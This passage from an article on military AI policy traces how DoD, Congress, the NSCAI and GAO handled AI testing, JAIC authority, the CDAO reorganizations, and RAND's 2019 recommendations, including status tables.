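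Problems with data and talent would slow even the office systems. DoD often failed to collect data, or stored only summaries that lacked the detail needed for machine learning. Interviewees said it could take most of a year to get access to a data set and up to six more months to understand it. A database might list the number of tanks at a base without explaining whether that included broken ones. Data from different systems often could not be combined, and when contractors worked on DoD's data, it could become unclear who owned the result. RAND advised DoD to treat data as a critical resource, collect and curate it better, and share it more widely while protecting it (S-3). It also proposed that the chief data officer release some data sets to outside researchers (T-7). DoD had no job classification for AI workers, so it could not easily track the ones it had, and it struggled to match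 companies on pay or speed of hiring. Companies told RAND that such workers typically moved on after two to four years. RAND recommended that DoD embrace "permeability", making it easy for people to move between military, civilian and outside jobs, and that it be more open about its work, because its mission would do little to attract recruits if nobody could talk about it (S-4).

### Rules for testing AI since 2019

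The Department of Defense has since written much more detailed rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The manual covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how much damage it can do. Many of its provisions deal with problems that RAND had described.

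Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, so that developers can't tune a launcher detector to the images used to test it. The set must also include unfamiliar conditions, such as the forests missing from the detector's training data. Program managers must document the quality and limits of their data, and decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Test plans must include measures such as precision and recall, and others suited to the mission. Live-fire testers must try to poison the system's data and deceive it. Testers must also support monitoring of fielded systems, including ways to disengage a system or return to an earlier version.

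The manual also made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office absorbed the JAIC in 2022, responsible for issuing guidance and best practices on testing AI. The officer must coordinate with the research and operational test offices on shared tools. RAND had proposed a similar role for the JAIC in S-2, though assigning the role does not show how good the guidance or tools have been.

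These rules improve practice, but they do not solve the scientific problem. An independent test measures performance only on the cases it includes, and an enemy can still come up with a new one. Five years after RAND's report, the Department of Defense also excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning from the manual until specialized test procedures for them matured. Such systems could still be tested under the general policy for operational and live-fire tests in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024).

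The Department of Defense (2025) published a guidebook on the developmental testing of autonomous systems, which engineers do while still building them. It covers continuous testing, adversarial testing and "runtime assurance", a form of monitoring in which a safeguard can step in while the system is running. A good backup could ease RAND's worry about taking a system offline, but the safeguard still has to detect the fault in time.

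### Cuts to the operational test office

Less than six months after the manual took effect, DoD sharply reduced the office that wrote it. In a May 27, 2025, memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support, though the office could ask to restore that support after 60 days. He said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

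Sources count the cut differently. The office had 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, instead counted authorized civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. A letter of August 12, 2026, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), quotes those figures from a GAO audit completed in June. The number of weapons programs the office oversaw also fell, from 265 to 173, but the number per authorized civilian post rose from about two to almost six.

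Warren and the other lawmakers who signed the letter had reason to choose the most worrying findings because they wanted DoD to reverse the cuts, but the findings came from GAO. Some remaining staff told GAO's auditors that they had been given more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

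The audit covered weapons in general, so it does not show how many AI systems lost oversight. The services' own test agencies also still run most of the tests. But AI testing needs specialists and repeated checks after a system enters service, and a smaller office will find it harder to review that work. Outsiders will also find the testing harder to follow, because all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31, 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

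In December 2025, GAO reported that DoD's broader testing policies, which cover most weapons spending, also largely failed to reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. Early involvement was also RAND's aim in T-5. The lawmakers wrote that, as of August 2026, DoD and the services had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

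## Did the report shape the Pentagon's later reorganizations?

Dana Deasy, DoD's Chief Information Officer, called the report a "thorough and thoughtful critique". He said DoD would use it to plan its next steps, along with recent reports from the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent panel that Congress had created. Breaking Defense thought Congress was certain to at least consider strengthening the JAIC in the defense act for fiscal year 2021.

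The JAIC's spokesman, Arlo Abrahamson, gave RAND less credit, telling MeriTalk that DoD had "not been standing still" since it commissioned the study and that DoD and Congress had reached some of the same conclusions. There is some evidence for this. Deputy Secretary David Norquist had made the JAIC's director the senior official for AI two months before RAND published its report. The defense act for fiscal year 2020, which Congress finished the same week the report came out, already required regular reports on the JAIC.

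Over the next six years, DoD and Congress repeatedly changed who was in charge of military AI. They moved the JAIC up the hierarchy, let it sign its own contracts and then folded it into a larger office. RAND may have contributed to these changes, but the case that the NSCAI influenced Congress is stronger. The 2021 law also left out the power over the services' budgets that was central to RAND's Option 1.

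### The commission's proposal

The NSCAI published its proposals for the JAIC in March 2020, three months after RAND's report. *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) advised that the JAIC's director report directly to the Secretary of Defense and that a three-star general or admiral with significant operational experience continue to lead the center. It also proposed a steering committee on emerging technology with three co-chairs: DoD's Deputy Secretary, the Joint Chiefs' vice chairman and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

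Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, explained the change in reporting lines in Defense News' *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020). AI had to compete with many other priorities for DoD's budget, so the commission thought the department's leaders had to be "driving" the investment.

The commissioners' diagnosis was close to RAND's. They listed "unclear and misaligned authorities" among the obstacles to adopting AI, and RAND's first recommendation was to align authorities with the mission. But the commission's remedy was to have the JAIC's director report to someone who already had power, without giving the JAIC more power of its own. Neither of RAND's options called for the director to report to someone new.

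### What Congress changed in 2021

A House subcommittee's draft for the fiscal year 2021 act, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*, proposed making the Deputy Secretary responsible for coordinating AI across DoD and putting the JAIC under the Deputy's direct authority. The Chief Information Officer would have kept only the administrative duties that the Deputy chose to delegate. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want Joint AI Center directly under deputy secretary of Defense*, the subcommittee meant to raise the JAIC's profile as its influence spread through the military.

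Congress settled on something weaker in the final act, which took effect on January 1, 2021. Under Section 232, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), the JAIC's director would report to the Deputy Secretary "without intervening authority" for two years. After that, the arrangement would continue only if the Deputy Secretary chose to extend it and told Congress. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* explains that the director would no longer report to the Chief Information Officer.

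This gave the director much more regular access to the Deputy than the yearly hearing RAND had asked for, but no authority to redirect a service's money.

Congress did give the JAIC a stronger claim on the services' data. It required the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations within 180 days to ensure that the JAIC's director could find, use and share data and models from the services and other parts of DoD. Given the delays RAND had found, this could have been a significant change if DoD enforced it.

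The other new power was acquisition authority. The JAIC had none until then, C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) reported, so it depended on other offices to buy things for it. Section 808, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808*, let the director buy technology and services for the center's own activities. The JAIC would get an acquisition executive and at least ten staff from elsewhere in DoD to help. The executive could negotiate agreements with the military services but remained subordinate to DoD's acquisition chief. Congress set the authority to expire on October 1, 2025.

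Sources differ on how much the JAIC could spend this way. Congress limited new contracts to $75 million "out of the funds made available in each of fiscal years" 2021 through 2025. That reads like an annual limit, which would allow up to $375 million over five years. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes it as a total of $75 million through 2025. Even an annual limit would cover only about a quarter of the JAIC's 2021 budget of $278.2 million.

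The new acquisition authority was not the budget authority RAND had in mind, because it covered only the JAIC's own money.

In the earlier example of two overlapping truck-maintenance projects, the 2021 act would give the JAIC legal backing to request the Army's and Marine Corps' truck data. The JAIC could also buy a shared tool and offer it to both services. If the Army still preferred its own $20 million project, the JAIC's director could raise the matter with the Deputy Secretary without going through the Chief Information Officer, but could not stop the project. Disputes would work in much the same way under Option 2, except that RAND had also proposed a council to settle most of them earlier.

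The House bill came closer than the final act to creating such a council. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020), the bill provided for a board of directors "over the JAIC", with senior DoD officials and outsiders as members. In the final act, Congress replaced it with a board of advisors made up entirely of outside experts, who could advise on strategy, ethics and recruitment but could not speak for the services or commit them to anything.

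Section 234, a less prominent provision, matched RAND's advice well. It required DoD to find at least five uses for existing AI in areas such as personnel, auditing and financial management, and to test commercial technology for them. RAND had recommended starting with this kind of enterprise AI. However, Congress presented the work as part of DoD's wider management reforms and put the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in charge, with the JAIC in a coordinating role.

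### From building AI to helping others build it

While Congress was expanding the JAIC's powers, the center's role was changing. By December 2020 it was moving away from its own AI projects toward finding and solving problems within the services, C4ISRNET reported. GAO later said the center's new role was to provide other parts of DoD with technical services, expertise, best practices and help with acquisition.

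This looks more like RAND's fallback option than like either of its main ones, and RAND had expected the fallback to bring slower progress. The JAIC still had six mission initiatives of its own in June 2021, including one that used old maintenance records to predict which aircraft would need unusually long repairs.

The JAIC's budget did not fall when its role changed. GAO put it at $89 million in fiscal year 2019, $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. The 2021 figure was about a third of the $841 million DoD had requested for AI that year, but the request left out some of DoD's AI spending, so the JAIC's real share was smaller. Most of the money remained with other parts of DoD, which is why RAND had been so concerned with authority over it.

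The JAIC and the Chief Information Officer also set up an executive steering group over a working group and nine subcommittees. By March 2020 the steering group had approved a single definition of AI for DoD, so it could settle at least some questions for the whole department. The JAIC's director told GAO that the center was still moving from adopting AI to integrating it, and that scaling it would come in a third phase.

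### The JAIC's replacement

The JAIC did not last long enough to oversee much of that third phase. On December 8, 2021, the Deputy Secretary ordered the creation of an office for a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The new office began work on February 1, 2022, and DoD planned to close the JAIC by the end of September.

The Deputy Secretary's memo set out how the JAIC, the Chief Data Officer and the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) would relate to the new office. Like the JAIC before it, the CDAO would report directly to the Deputy Secretary. Putting data and AI under one leader made sense given RAND's finding that poor data had held back even DoD's simpler AI projects, but RAND had not proposed a merger. JAIC officials told GAO in December 2021 that the memo's changes concerned reporting structure, which suggests they did not see them as a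 large transfer of power from the services.

Tarraf and colleagues expected the JAIC to evolve over ten or more years. They thought that if it succeeded, AI skills would spread through the department, and DoD might eventually close it for that reason. DoD instead replaced it after about four years with a bigger central office. The change is consistent with RAND's case for central leadership, but it does not mean the JAIC had finished its job.

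DoD's next AI strategy, published in November 2023, gave a CDAO Council a role in setting and monitoring performance measures. RAND had wanted its proposed JAIC council to help with metrics too. In this respect, DoD moved toward RAND's Option 2 four years after the report.

According to GAO, DoD realigned the CDAO in August 2025 and ordered changes to its charter. The office, which had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, now came under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The move could bring the CDAO closer to DoD's researchers, but it fit poorly with Option 2, which relied on the Deputy Secretary to settle disputes.

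### What GAO found in 2022

GAO's March 2022 review is a useful check on how much had changed since RAND's interviews. The House Armed Services Committee had requested the review in its report on the fiscal year 2021 bill. GAO read DoD's plans, interviewed officials and surveyed people in 39 organizations about how they worked together on AI.

It found several of the problems RAND had described. Only one of DoD's nine AI-related strategies and plans fully covered activities, milestones and performance measures, and none fully described the resources needed. The JAIC's first inventory of DoD's AI activities, sent to Congress in April 2021, left out classified work. Officials were also still writing guidance on which parts of DoD were responsible for what.

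More than two years after RAND's report, DoD had still not supplied the missing metrics or clarified its division of labor. GAO's findings do not prove that DoD had ignored RAND, because several of the plans dated from 2019 and GAO judged them against its own list of what a strategy should contain, including risks and outside factors.

GAO made seven recommendations, and DoD agreed with all of them. GAO lists six as implemented and one as open.

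| What GAO recommended | Status | What DoD did |
|---|---|---|
| Make future AI strategies comprehensive | Closed | Published a new strategy in November 2023 |
| Review AI strategies periodically | Closed | Set up a yearly review in guidance of March 2024 |
| Plan the inventory of AI activities | Closed | Gave the White House budget office a high-level road map |
| Define outcomes and performance indicators | Closed | Set goals in 2023 and a process for choosing indicators in 2024 |
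| Plan the Joint Common Foundation | Closed | Merged key parts into another data platform, then adopted alternatives |
| Agree on common AI terms | Closed | Issued a memo on terminology in September 2023 |
| Define roles in AI collaboration | Open | Issued a CDAO charter in November 2024, but had not published a further directive on roles by August 2025 |

GAO closes a recommendation when it accepts DoD's response, which can happen even when a project ends. For example, DoD stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation, the shared platform that RAND's interviewees had been enthusiastic about. GAO still closed the recommendation because DoD had written a road map and people across the department were using the alternatives.

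The open recommendation is the one closest to RAND's criticism that the JAIC's role was unclear. Nearly six years after RAND's report, DoD had not published the directive meant to define how the JAIC's successor and the services should work together.

### How much influence did RAND have?

RAND's report came out before most of these changes, and some of them resemble its advice. The timing and resemblance alone are weak evidence of influence, because many others were giving DoD similar advice. Some of RAND's own interviewees had already wanted an AI agency that reported to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. In June 2020, DoD's Inspector General also urged the JAIC to account for AI projects accurately and develop ways to share data.

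A better test is to look for ideas that appeared in only one set of recommendations. RAND's most distinctive proposals were JAIC authority over the services' budgets, a council of service AI leaders, and five-year road maps with baselines and metrics. Congress included none of these in the AI provisions described above. It did authorize a steering committee on emerging technology, as the NSCAI had proposed, but made it optional and left the Office of the Director of National Intelligence off the list of members. It also moved the JAIC's director up the hierarchy, as the commission wanted, but had the director report to the Deputy Secretary instead of the Secretary.

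Congress also credited the commission by name. In its log of amendments for the July 2020 markup of the bill, the House Armed Services Committee (2020) described one from James Langevin as "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" and one from Elise Stefanik as a package of the commission's proposals. The resulting bill had sections on training personnel staff in AI, workspaces for people awaiting security clearances, and hiring professors part-time, all of which were on the commission's March list. The law firm DLA Piper (2020) reported that both the House and Senate bills included many of the commission's recommendations.

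This credit does not clearly extend to the JAIC's move. The subcommittee had put the move in its draft before the full committee considered those amendments, and it named neither the commission nor RAND when explaining the provision. The commission is the more likely source because it had specifically proposed a higher reporting line shortly before. But lawmakers or their staff could have come up with the idea themselves.

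There is a reasonable circumstantial case that the report influenced the reorganizations. RAND had met the staffers who drafted Section 238, which Congress later amended to move the JAIC, so people who worked on the amendment probably knew of the study. Its criticism that the JAIC lacked visibility and authority would have been useful to anyone arguing for a stronger center, even someone who preferred a different remedy from RAND's. Deasy's promise to consider the report is also some evidence of influence, though he named two other sources of advice in the same sentence.

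Congress deleted Section 238(e), the clause that had required the study, in the 2021 act, probably because the study was finished. The deletion is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress agreed with the study. Tarraf and colleagues repeated their recommendations in a 2021 brief, 25 days after the act became law, but they were summarizing their 2019 work and did not assess the new law.

RAND probably strengthened a case that others were already making. The evidence does not show that RAND caused the reorganizations, and DoD's later changes moved both toward and away from its advice.

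The table below shows the status of RAND's recommendations on organization as of September 2025. "Partly done" means DoD or Congress took a similar step, whether or not RAND prompted it.

| RAND's recommendation | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| S-1: Match authority and resources to the mission | Partly done | The JAIC gained a direct line to the Deputy Secretary, contracting power and a larger budget, but the 2021 act gave it no control of the services' budgets. DoD realigned its successor in 2025. |
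| T-1: Five-year JAIC road map with baselines and metrics | Partly done | DoD set goals in 2023 and a process for metrics in 2024, after the JAIC had closed. |
| T-2: Similar road maps for the services | Unknown | The services wrote or revised AI plans, but most lacked full milestones and measures in 2022. |
| T-3: Regular reviews of all AI investments | Partly done | DoD began an inventory in 2021. Whether it used the inventory to redirect spending is unknown. |
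| T-4: Regular technical workshop | Unknown | DoD set up committees and working groups on AI, but these are not the workshop RAND described. |
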